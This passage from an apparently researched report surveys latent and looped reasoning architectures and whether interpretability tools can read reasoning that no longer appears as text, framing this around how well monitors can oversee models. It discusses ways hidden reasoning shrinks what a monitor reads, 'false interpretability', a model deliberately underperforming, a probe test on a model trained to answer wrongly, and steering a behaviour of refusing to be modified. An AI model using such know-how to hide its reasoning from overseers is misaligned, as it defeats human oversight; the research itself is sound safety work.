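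A bound on depth also describes only what a design allows, not what a model actually does. A network can spend many of its layers on work that a shallower one could do equally well. Developers can also increase silent reasoning without increasing depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention a method that trains a model to perform several steps of its chain of thought inside a single forward pass. The number of layers and the depth stay the same, but the model writes less, so a monitor has less to read.

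Tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought (its no-CoT capability) come closer to measuring how much of the available depth it uses. But they require a finished model, and the results depend on how testers draw out its abilities. A model that is only told to answer immediately may perform below its ability, deliberately or not. If testers fine-tune it on similar problems to get its best performance, they may increase the no-CoT capability they are trying to measure.

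## Whether recurrence and latent reasoning pay

Developers will accept the drawbacks of hidden depth only if it gives them a better model for the same resources. Whether it does depends on whether the models compared have the same number of parameters or the same amount of training computation. A looped model is deeper than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, so it tends to perform better. If both get the same amount of training computation, the ordinary model can be larger or learn from more text, and it often wins. Many published results hold only one of these resources fixed.

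### Replacing written steps with vectors

Coconut, the latent chain-of-thought model that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024, first reads a question as text. A special marker then switches it to feeding vectors back into itself as input instead of writing words. After a set number of these steps, another marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. For a maths problem with a three-step written solution, the model first learns to write all three steps and the answer. Two vectors then replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer. Two more vectors replace the second step, and so on until no written steps remain. Training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors only have to help the model predict what follows, not reproduce the words they replaced.

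The researchers started from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They tested it on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. In ProsQA, the harder of the two, the model must find a route through a web of statements such as "every A is a B", many of which lead nowhere.

| Test | Answer only | Written reasoning | Coconut |
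|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Coconut did clearly worse than written reasoning on maths, although it used only about 8 steps and tokens per problem compared with 25. It did clearly better on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues attribute to a vector's ability to keep several routes open where a written step commits the model to one. Training in stages was essential, because without it the maths score fell to 14.4%, below that of a model that answered without reasoning first.

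Two successors narrowed the gap on maths by giving the vectors more guidance during training. CODI, from 2025, trains one model to reason both in writing and in vectors, and to have similar activations just before the answer in both cases. On GSM8K it almost matched written reasoning with GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%), but trailed by six points with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. SIM-CoT adds a decoder during training that has to recover each written step from the corresponding vectors. It beat written reasoning by about two points with GPT-2, and came closer to it but still trailed with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, which is about the largest size used in published work of this type. Written solutions to GSM8K problems are also very short, so these results are weak evidence about problems that take thousands of tokens.

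*Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) examines why rewarding only the final answer trains vectors badly. If two different questions lead to the same vector and the model has nothing else to go on, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it cannot distinguish this case from two questions that are hard. It also provides almost no guidance on questions the model could have answered without the vectors.

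The proposed remedy adds another objective, such as keeping the vectors for different questions apart. In systems built from models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 3.3 points for a single model and 3.5 points for several models that exchange vectors. These gains are relative to an earlier way of training vectors, not to written reasoning. Without the new objective, models that received vectors from another model did worse than models that received the correct text.

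The best recent result for latent reasoning is in Cheng and Zhang's *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (2026). They trained small four-layer models from scratch on a version of ProsQA with routes of three to six steps, then tested them on routes of seven to twelve. The latent models, trained without worked solutions, did best on the longer routes. The model that wrote out its reasoning did worst on them, even though it was trained on correct proofs and did well on short routes.

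Cheng and Zhang also found why the written-reasoning model failed. At the first step, it tended to choose between branches by how many connections each had, which was often a good guide in the training puzzles. So it failed partly because it did not learn the right method from perfect proofs. Current reasoning models learn by trial and error to notice mistakes and go back, but this model had no chance to learn that. The result shows that a latent chain can discover a search method that works on longer problems, but it is weak evidence that written reasoning cannot.

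*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists speed among the advantages of latent reasoning. A chain like Coconut's saves time, as it saves computation, only if one vector replaces several tokens.

### Looping at a single position

A latent chain of thought adds a new position for each step, just as text does, while recurrent depth repeats the computation at the same position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that written reasoning and Coconut both fill up the model's context as they go, while repeated layers do not.

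Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the best-known open example, Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers, which form three groups. Two layers at the start, P, turn the text x into vectors e. The middle four layers, R, run r times, and the last two, C, turn the result into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

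sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer passes. The starting state, s₀, is random, which encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point. Every loop also receives e again, because improving a guess step by step requires repeatedly checking it against the problem. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

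The design was hard to train. In the first large run, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run succeeded after the researchers changed how the model rescales its vectors and made it learn more slowly.

The finished model scored much higher when it ran more loops. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0% with one loop and 42% with 32. The model wrote out its working in this test, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, its score rose from 23% with four loops to 38% with 32.

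Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin without recurrence on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10% on GSM8K and the twin 2%. They conclude that recurrence helps most on harder tasks and cite the science questions as an example, but their figures are less clear. The looped model led by only 2 points on the hard science questions and by 7 on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of facts.

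The two models had the same number of parameters and the same amount of training data, but at 32 loops the looped model did about 16 times as many layer passes per token as its twin. With that much computation, the twin could have generated about 16 times as many tokens, or the researchers could have trained a much larger model.

OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, allows a rough comparison at similar training computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training the looped model took about as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer would. Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives 32 billion × 0.8 trillion for the looped model and 7 billion × 4 trillion for OLMo 2, so OLMo 2 used only about 10% more. It scored 66% on the same maths test. Its training data was also more carefully chosen, so recurrence may not explain the whole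 gap, but this comparison doesn't suggest that looping was the better use of the computation.

### How much a loop is worth

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, made looped models easier to train. They write each loop as

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Be + R(hₜ, e)

where A is a matrix that determines how much of the old state survives, and B does the same for the input. If A multiplies some part of the state by 1.1 at each loop, that part grows more than 100-fold in 50 loops. Training runs that failed had learned a matrix of this kind, so the researchers restricted A to values that shrink the state.

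With eight loops, the looped models beat ordinary transformers with the same parameter count and training data at every size from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of language tasks, close to the 25.4 scored by an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. Needing fewer parameters is useful on a phone, where memory is scarce.

With the number of parameters fixed, the best number of loops grew as roughly the 0.4th power of training computation, and the best amount of text as the 0.78th power. A developer with ten times the computation should therefore use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. Looping helped only with enough training computation for the model's size. At 370 million parameters, the looped model scored lower than one without loops at the smallest amount of computation (15.2 against 16.8) and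 higher at the largest (20.1 against 18.1).

A large company is not usually stuck with a fixed number of parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran the comparison that matters more to it. All of their models performed 20 layer passes per token, but some ran 20 different layers while others repeated a smaller block two, four or eight times. This made the cost of training on a token and of generating one nearly equal across the models. They fitted 116 training runs to the formula

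L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, D is the number of training tokens, N_once counts the parameters that run once and N_rec those that run r times. E, A, B, α and β are constants. The exponent φ measures what a loop is worth. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

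The result was 0.46, so running a block four times is worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks, but takes as much computation as running four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion. This is more favorable to looping than the guesses Alexander got from Fable, in which doubling the layers by looping was worth about an eighth as much as doubling the real layers. But ordinary models still did better at every compute budget, and the gap grew with more loops.

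How developers build and train the model also affects φ. Sending gradients back through only the later loops, a common way to save computation, lowered φ to 0.38. Carrying two parallel streams of information between loops raised it to 0.65, and a model with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets. In a similar result from *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a model with two fully trained loops had a loss only 0.008 nats higher than an ordinary model's at equal training computation, with 27–32% fewer non-embedding parameters. This means it gave the correct next tokens about 0.8% less probability on average. With 8% more computation, it did slightly better than the ordinary model.

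Two loops therefore reduce performance little or not at all in a good design, but the evidence for many loops is much less favorable. These experiments were small, however. The largest scaling experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 15,000 times fewer than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Schwethelm and colleagues checked one pair of models at about 20 times as many operations and found a similar deficit for four loops.

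Predicting text and reasoning are also different tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at predicting text and recalling facts but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. In their own tests of maths and reasoning, they found no consistent difference, and they call the question unresolved.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes looping and mixture-of-experts designs as complementary. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, and adding experts does the reverse. A company with plenty of memory and too few processors therefore has more reason to add experts. It may still want a few loops after doing so, since the two designs can be combined.

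### Questions that loops help with

Looped models have a clearer advantage at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer usually retrieves the first fact in its early layers and has to retrieve the second in its later ones. If training stored the fact about Lennon's wife only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can retrieve the fact on the next loop.

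Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with 40,000 invented facts. The models learned all of them, but 5% never appeared in a training question that combined two facts. A four-layer model that looped through its layers twice learned to combine even these. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation and has about twice as many parameters in its layers, never learned to do so, however long it trained.

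In another experiment, the researchers trained looped models on chains of facts that gradually became longer. A model trained with eight loops learned to follow chains of up to 16 facts, and up to 24 when it used extra loops to answer. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not improve with extra loops.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, rebuilt a published 30-million-parameter model of this type. The typical number of loops before the right answer ranked first rose from one for a single fact to four for a chain of ten. One loop of four layers can therefore cover two or three facts, so a few loops might replace several written steps. Both studies used models trained only on an invented world of a few hundred or a few thousand entities, and nobody has shown that the advantage is as large in a model trained on ordinary text.

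### Where extra loops stop helping

More loops eventually make answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, the model's preference for the correct answer rose with each loop to a peak and then declined. Their most robust model, which they trained with varying numbers of loops, stopped improving on long chains after about 15 loops. The peak was also lower for harder questions, so the loops helped less on them.

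*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) analyzes looped models theoretically on graph problems. In these problems, a model can connect points up to 3^L steps apart after L loops, so four loops reach 81 steps. But the rule that spreads information further at each loop also determines how many loops the model can safely run.

Ordinary text shows a plateau much earlier. Prairie and colleagues found that a model's gains level off near the average number of loops it trained with. They fit the error after T loops with

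L(T) = L_∞ + Z e^(−zT)

where L_∞ is the lowest error the model can reach and Z and z are constants. Each extra loop removes the same fraction of what is left to gain. A developer therefore cannot train a model cheaply with eight loops and expect it to become a much better reasoner with 80.

The plateau also depends on the task. Huginn came close to its best score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, after eight loops, while its maths scores kept improving. On the science questions, it levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The extra loops seem to help it use information in the prompt. They could not supply facts it had never stored, and it did much better on one test when the researchers gave it a relevant fact.

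*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) addresses overthinking by changing how each iteration passes its state to the next. Its method, InfiLoop, is for small recursive reasoning models, not general language models. If a similar method worked in a language model, the number of useful loops could grow much faster than these results suggest.

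Loops take time and memory even where they help. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds a full pass through the repeated layers, which cannot start until the previous pass finishes, and normally its own entries in the key-value cache. Huginn scored no lower on a conversation test when it reused a cache with room for only four loops, but this is the kind of sharing that lets an unreadable path grow from token to token. It could also stop looping once its prediction had almost stopped changing, with only a small loss on the same test. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped their models too early, because a prediction can settle while it is still uncertain. They got better results by also requiring the prediction to be confident.

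### Memory of a fixed size

State-space models and linear attention offer a different bargain. They save memory and time on long texts, but lose some ability to recall what they have read. In the simplest kind of linear attention, the state is a matrix S, and each token adds the product of its value and key vectors:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

To look something up, the layer multiplies the state by a query q:

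Sₜq = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q)

If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to the third key returns exactly the third value. But a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such keys, so from the 129th token at the latest, keys overlap and a lookup returns a blend of several values. Full attention avoids this limit by storing every key and value separately, which is why its cache keeps growing.

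Newer designs manage the limited space better. Mamba lets old information fade at a rate that depends on the text, and DeltaNet removes the value the state holds under a key before writing a new one. But the layer still has to discard information before it processes the question that might require it.

In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat a transformer on many tasks, but did worse on those that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid in which only about 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 of the team's standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. The researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. At this size, a few attention layers thus made up for most of the weakness caused by Mamba's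 fixed-size state.

### What developers have released

Open-weight models show which of these designs developers chose when they had to pay for a large training run. The layer patterns below come from the companies' own model descriptions.

| Model | Released | Feed-forward layers | Layers that mix information between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | experts | full attention in all 61 |
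| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | ordinary | 5 with short-range attention to 1 with full attention |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | experts | full attention in all 94 |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | experts | 7 linear to 1 full |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | experts | full attention in all 61 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | experts | 3 linear to 1 full |
| Granite 4.0 hybrids | October 2025 | ordinary or experts | 9 Mamba to 1 full |
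| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | experts | full attention in all |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | experts | 23 Mamba to 6 full |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | experts | 3 linear to 1 full |

Most of the large models use mixture-of-experts layers, and hybrids of linear and full attention have moved from smaller models into leading ones. Alibaba tried three linear layers to each full one in Qwen3-Next and kept that ratio for Qwen3.5. This cuts the part of the cache that grows with context length to about a quarter, which matters more as models write longer chains of thought and read longer documents. Kimi-K3 uses DeltaNet-type layers where Kimi K2 used full attention throughout, while MiniMax returned to full attention with M2. Pure state-space language models, such as Falcon Mamba from 2024, have stayed small.

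None of the models in the table loops its layers or reasons in a latent chain, but some other open-weight models do loop. IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop, a programming model released in January 2026, has 40 billion parameters and runs its shared layers twice. Huginn and Ouro, another looped language model, are much smaller, at roughly 3 billion parameters each. Schwethelm and colleagues note that these two often match much larger ordinary models on benchmarks, but that each added loop increases the computation needed to train them. Open-weight developers have so far changed the transformer mainly to save memory and computation, and have kept long reasoning in text.

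This record may be a poor guide to the most capable closed models. Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a mixture-of-experts transformer but did not publish details of its layers, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's architecture. OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra suggests that at least one company found a modest amount of looping worthwhile at a scale no academic group can test. Outsiders do not know how many loops the model uses, how many parameters looping saved, or what an ordinary model with the same training would have scored. They also do not know how many companies tried latent reasoning at scale and gave it up, since companies rarely publish failures.

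### A fair test at frontier scale

To show that latent reasoning beats written reasoning, a company would have to train two copies of the same pretrained transformer with reinforcement learning, one to reason in text and the other in vectors. Both would need the same problems and the same total computation, including the computation used to teach the second model to use vectors. The problems should be ones on which good written reasoning runs to tens of thousands of tokens, such as research mathematics or large programming tasks. Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA, but the written solutions there averaged about 50 tokens.

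The company would then test both models with a range of equal budgets for answering, measured in computation and in waiting time. A latent model that does better only on small budgets would be useful for quick answers, but developers would still want text for the hardest work. The case for switching would be strong if the latent model did better at every budget, including budgets so large that the other model no longer benefits from writing more, and if its lead held or grew when the company repeated the test with larger models.

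Looped models need a separate test because they can also reason in text. A looped model that scores higher while writing just as much would show that loops are useful, but not that they can replace written reasoning. The company would also have to limit how much each model writes and measure how quickly its score falls as the limit tightens. If the looped model kept its score with a tenth of the text and an ordinary model using the same compute did not, the loops would be doing reasoning that the ordinary model has to write down.

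## Whether interpretability tools work on other architectures

If developers move some reasoning out of the text, monitors will depend more on tools that read activations. Researchers built most of these tools for transformers, but probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens need only vectors, which every neural network produces, so they will run on almost any architecture. It is harder to establish that the explanations they yield are correct. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. They also have to check that the same pattern does not appear in models where the explanation must be false.

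### State-space and other recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early broad test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. They tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV models of up to 7 billion parameters. RWKV, like Mamba, is a recurrent design that developers can train in parallel.

One of the methods was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The researchers used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a certain behaviour, such as refusing to be modified, and the other shows the opposite. For each layer ℓ they calculated

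v_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ, behaviour) − mean(h_ℓ, opposite)

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at the answer. Adding a multiple of v_ℓ should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, and for some behaviours, such as flattery, steering did almost nothing in either model.

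Researchers can also steer recurrent models through the state they pass from token to token, which transformers lack. When Paulo and colleagues added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's state, the model answered an English request for a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the activations together worked only slightly better than steering either one alone, perhaps because changing the activations already alters the state.

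The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer, also worked much as it does in transformers, and its next-token predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. In Mamba's earliest layers it returned the token the model had just read, because Mamba uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token.

The test closest to a safety problem was whether probes could recover the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then applied them to hard questions that mentioned Bob. Several kinds of probe ranked a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50%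 for guessing. Results for the transformer were similar. However, the deception was very simple, and the researchers had correct labels to train the probes on.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between features in Mamba and in a transformer called Pythia. Sparse autoencoders do not find exactly the same features each time, so the ceiling for comparison is the 0.81 reached by two autoencoders trained on the same transformer. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity, so the result depends on having a tool that can translate both models into comparable units. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would most likely have its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

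They also compared a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the circuit helps the model follow the next "Harry" with "Potter". Mamba's version is built much like a transformer's, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position later, using a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. A researcher who copied the transformer analysis exactly would look for the information in the wrong place and reach a wrong explanation, even though the tools would run without errors.

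Attention weights are another thing that researchers lose when they leave transformers, since these weights show how much one position draws on another. Mamba has none, but its linear update makes it possible to calculate something similar. Repeatedly substituting hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ into itself, starting from an empty state, gives

hₜ = Σⱼ (AₜAₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) bⱼ

so the state is a sum with one term for each earlier position j. Hugo Pitorro and Marcos Treviso used a decomposition of this kind in *LaTIM* (2025) to measure how much each token contributes to later ones in tasks such as translation and copying. The method has to deal with the convolution too, because each bⱼ already mixes several neighbouring tokens. Even an exact decomposition would show only where information came from, which is also all that attention weights show in a transformer. It would not tell researchers what the information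 was or how the model used it. A classic recurrent network with a non-linear update does not break up into a sum like this at all.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree completely about how many features the architectures share. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, which steers Mamba models through narrow parts of their activations, puts the share of features that transfer at 5%. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, put it at 99.98%. They ran a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a Pythia model with 70 million on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For every Mamba feature m they found the Pythia feature p with the greatest overlap:

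J = (tokens where both m and p are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

They called a pair strongly aligned if J was above 0.35. But if two features are active equally often, a J of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the tokens where the other is. The best match in the study reached 0.41. The researchers chose their threshold after seeing the results and did not measure how much overlap would arise by chance, which could be large. For example, two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would both be active on a quarter of them, and at least one would be active on three-quarters, giving a J of 0.33.

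The 99.98% figure is therefore weak evidence of how similar the models are. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because they also matched Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia model trained from a different random starting point. That comparison shows how much similarity to expect when the architecture stays the same.

Nagaraj and colleagues also describe one Mamba feature that responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in a Spanish title. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to pack unrelated details together, which would make state-space models harder to interpret in places. But they acknowledge that the Mamba autoencoder's smaller number of features, 12,288 compared with 32,768 for Pythia, could have the same effect.

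### Whether latent reasoners use their vectors

Latent chains of thought are harder to interpret, because vectors replace the written reasoning that other models produce. Before trying to decode these vectors, researchers need to know whether the model uses them.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI models built from GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each normally produced six latent vectors before answering. The researchers cut this sequence short and checked whether the answer changed. On the two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning text before their answers stopped changing.

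Coconut's advantage on ProsQA probably came from its training rather than from any search using vectors. Its developers had attributed the advantage to the vectors' ability to keep several routes open. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models that could answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors, so that all three methods benefited from the same training data. On ProsQA, the Coconut versions scored the same whether they used vectors or answered immediately.

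On school maths problems, by contrast, models trained only to reason in vectors did worse when the researchers cut the chain of vectors short. But models trained in all three methods did at most 5.9 points better with vectors than when they answered immediately, and some did slightly worse. A model can come to rely on its vectors during training even if the problems do not require them.

### What the vectors contain

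To see what the vectors held on arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each one through the unembedding and listed the ten top-ranked tokens. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

They automated this check with a program that starts from the correct answer and works backward, looking for the numbers in each step among the tokens at earlier positions. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2, the program found a complete correct solution for 93% of the problems the model got right. For the other three models, it did so for 65% to 71%.

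These figures treat numbers from the question as already available, so only the intermediate results have to appear in the vectors. This is fair because the model can look back at the question, but it makes the test easier. When every number had to appear in the vectors, the figure for the GPT-2 Coconut model fell to 65%, and those for the others fell to between 8% and 17%. To check the method, the researchers also searched for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps. They found one of five such solutions only 2% to 8% of the time, so the ten-token lists rarely contained a solution by chance.

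A monitor would not have the correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore devised another method, in which they guess what calculation a vector might represent and test the guess by changing a number in the question. If the crosswords took 12 minutes instead of 10, for example, a vector that held 30 should now hold 36. On 460 suitable problems, they confirmed every step for 67% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers if all three changes per step had to work, and for 93% if one was enough.

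The researchers could decode chains much less often when the model's answer was wrong, by as much as 62 percentage points, so failure to decode a chain might be a sign that the answer is unreliable. But the share of decodable chains also fell by up to 49 points when they replaced GPT-2 with the larger Llama model in Coconut, although it changed little in CODI. If larger models in general have fewer decodable chains, these methods will be less effective on the models people most need to interpret.

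The researchers also caution that finding a solution in the vectors does not prove that the model used it. They add that Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. A model that developed latent reasoning without such examples might be much harder to decode.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from models of up to 8 billion parameters. They matched latent vectors with the activations that arise when a model writes out its reasoning, and found that a linear map could convert one into the other fairly well. When they passed the vectors through the unembedding, the top-ranked token was correct for the matching written step 38% of the time. They could also steer the model. Small edits to an early vector changed 21.5% to 24.1% of final answers, and edits based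 on what they had learned raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points without further training.

They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps, but some of their results suggest otherwise. Removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing one problem's vectors with another's changed just 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they did the same with written reasoning. If the vectors contained a full plan for solving the problem, swapping in the wrong plan should have changed far more answers. The most effective edit moved a vector in whatever direction made the correct answer more likely. Its success shows that the vector can influence the answer, but a direction found this way need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a step.

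### Why controls matter

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether the patterns that researchers find in latent vectors come from latent reasoning. They compared Coconut and CODI with a control that went through the same staged training as Coconut but could not feed vectors back into itself, and instead had "pause" tokens that were the same for every problem. Like filler text, these tokens gave the model only extra positions at which to compute. They also trained a version of Coconut with its training stages partly mixed up. All the models started from the smallest version of GPT-2.

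The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the latent vectors or pause tokens in place and with all of them removed.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Logic puzzles, removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

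Coconut's developers reported that its vectors seem to search outward from the starting point of a logic puzzle. After one vector, the model assigns probability to several categories one step away. After two, it favours categories two steps away, increasingly those that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found this pattern in Coconut, but just as clearly in the pause-token model, which had no recurrence to search with. The Coconut model with mixed stages still had recurrence and solved 96% of the puzzles, yet its pattern ran in the opposite direction.

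The arithmetic results were similarly surprising. Tokens decoded from the pause-token model matched correct intermediate results more often than those from CODI, although CODI answered far more problems correctly. A model trained only to reason in writing showed some of the same patterns. The original GPT-2, which had no training on these tasks, showed almost none of them, so the decoding method alone was not producing the patterns.

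Suppose a researcher decodes "7" from a vector while a model works out (3 + 4) × 5. The model may have stored the 7 to multiply it by 5 at the next step. Or it may have calculated the answer from the question by some other route and left the 7 behind as a by-product. If the same 7 appears in a model that cannot pass vectors to itself, finding it is not evidence that the model reasons through the latent loop. To show that the model uses the 7, the researcher would have to replace it with, for example, an 8 and see whether the answer changes from 35 to 40.

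A monitor with this flaw could be worse than none, because it might show reassuring reasoning that didn't produce the decision. Aswal and colleagues call this "false interpretability" and argue that researchers should find out which parts of a vector affect the answer before trying to interpret those parts. In their tests on arithmetic, the influence was concentrated in a few directions. Removing those directions made every model less accurate, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

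The researchers ran the models on one arithmetic problem, corrupted the activations with those from another, and then restored only the latent vectors. In Coconut and CODI, this recovered the original output better than restoring other parts of the model did. The vectors therefore clearly carry something that matters on these problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's work makes it likely that this includes intermediate results. But nobody has shown that these models solve the problems by following the steps that people decode from the vectors.

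A convincing demonstration may need models that have to use their latent vectors. Cheng and Zhang provide the best example, using the four-layer models they trained from scratch to find long routes. They made pairs of puzzles whose connections differed only at a chosen number of steps from the start. A model that searches one level at a time should treat both puzzles alike until it reaches that level. The researchers then moved a latent vector from one puzzle to the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. In one type of latent model, the vectors diverged and redirected the answer in the order expected from a step-by-step search. The pattern was less clear in a second type, and a control with pause tokens did not strongly show it, as expected. The intervention on the first type confirmed a specific prediction, but the models were tiny and the researchers knew what kind of algorithm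 to look for.

All of these studies used mathematics, logic or common-sense questions. None tested whether a monitor could catch a latent reasoner pursuing a harmful goal.

### Reading a looped model between loops

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether the logit lens and a similar tool could reveal step-by-step reasoning inside the looped model Huginn. The researchers gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer without writing out any steps, and ran its four recurrent layers 16 times.

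They decoded the activations after every layer with the ordinary logit lens and with the coda lens, which first passes the activations through Huginn's two final layers. Those layers normally turn the result of the last loop into a prediction. The two lenses gave very different results. At the end of a loop, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced numbers from the same vector. After the first layer of a loop, the logit lens produced mostly numbers, while the coda lens produced general words such as "answer".

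This is probably because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers learned to decode its state at the end of any loop, but not halfway through one. A researcher who tried only one lens could easily conclude that the model was unreadable at a point where another lens gives a clear result. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake, because a lens that always produces numbers on arithmetic problems may look more informative than it is.

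Lu and colleagues then looked for signs that Huginn reasons in steps. They selected 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were both single digits. When working out 2 × 3 + 1, a model that reasons in steps should first rank 6 highly and only later 7. Instead, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank during the first few loops, with the final result ahead. For most problems, the order reversed around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was rechecking its answer, but the researchers did not pursue this.

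The researchers describe this as little evidence for a latent chain of thought, and acknowledge that their tools may have missed something. There may also have been little to find, since Huginn solved only 19% of these simple problems without writing out its steps, and about 5% of school maths problems however many loops it ran. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about models that can reason well without writing out their steps.

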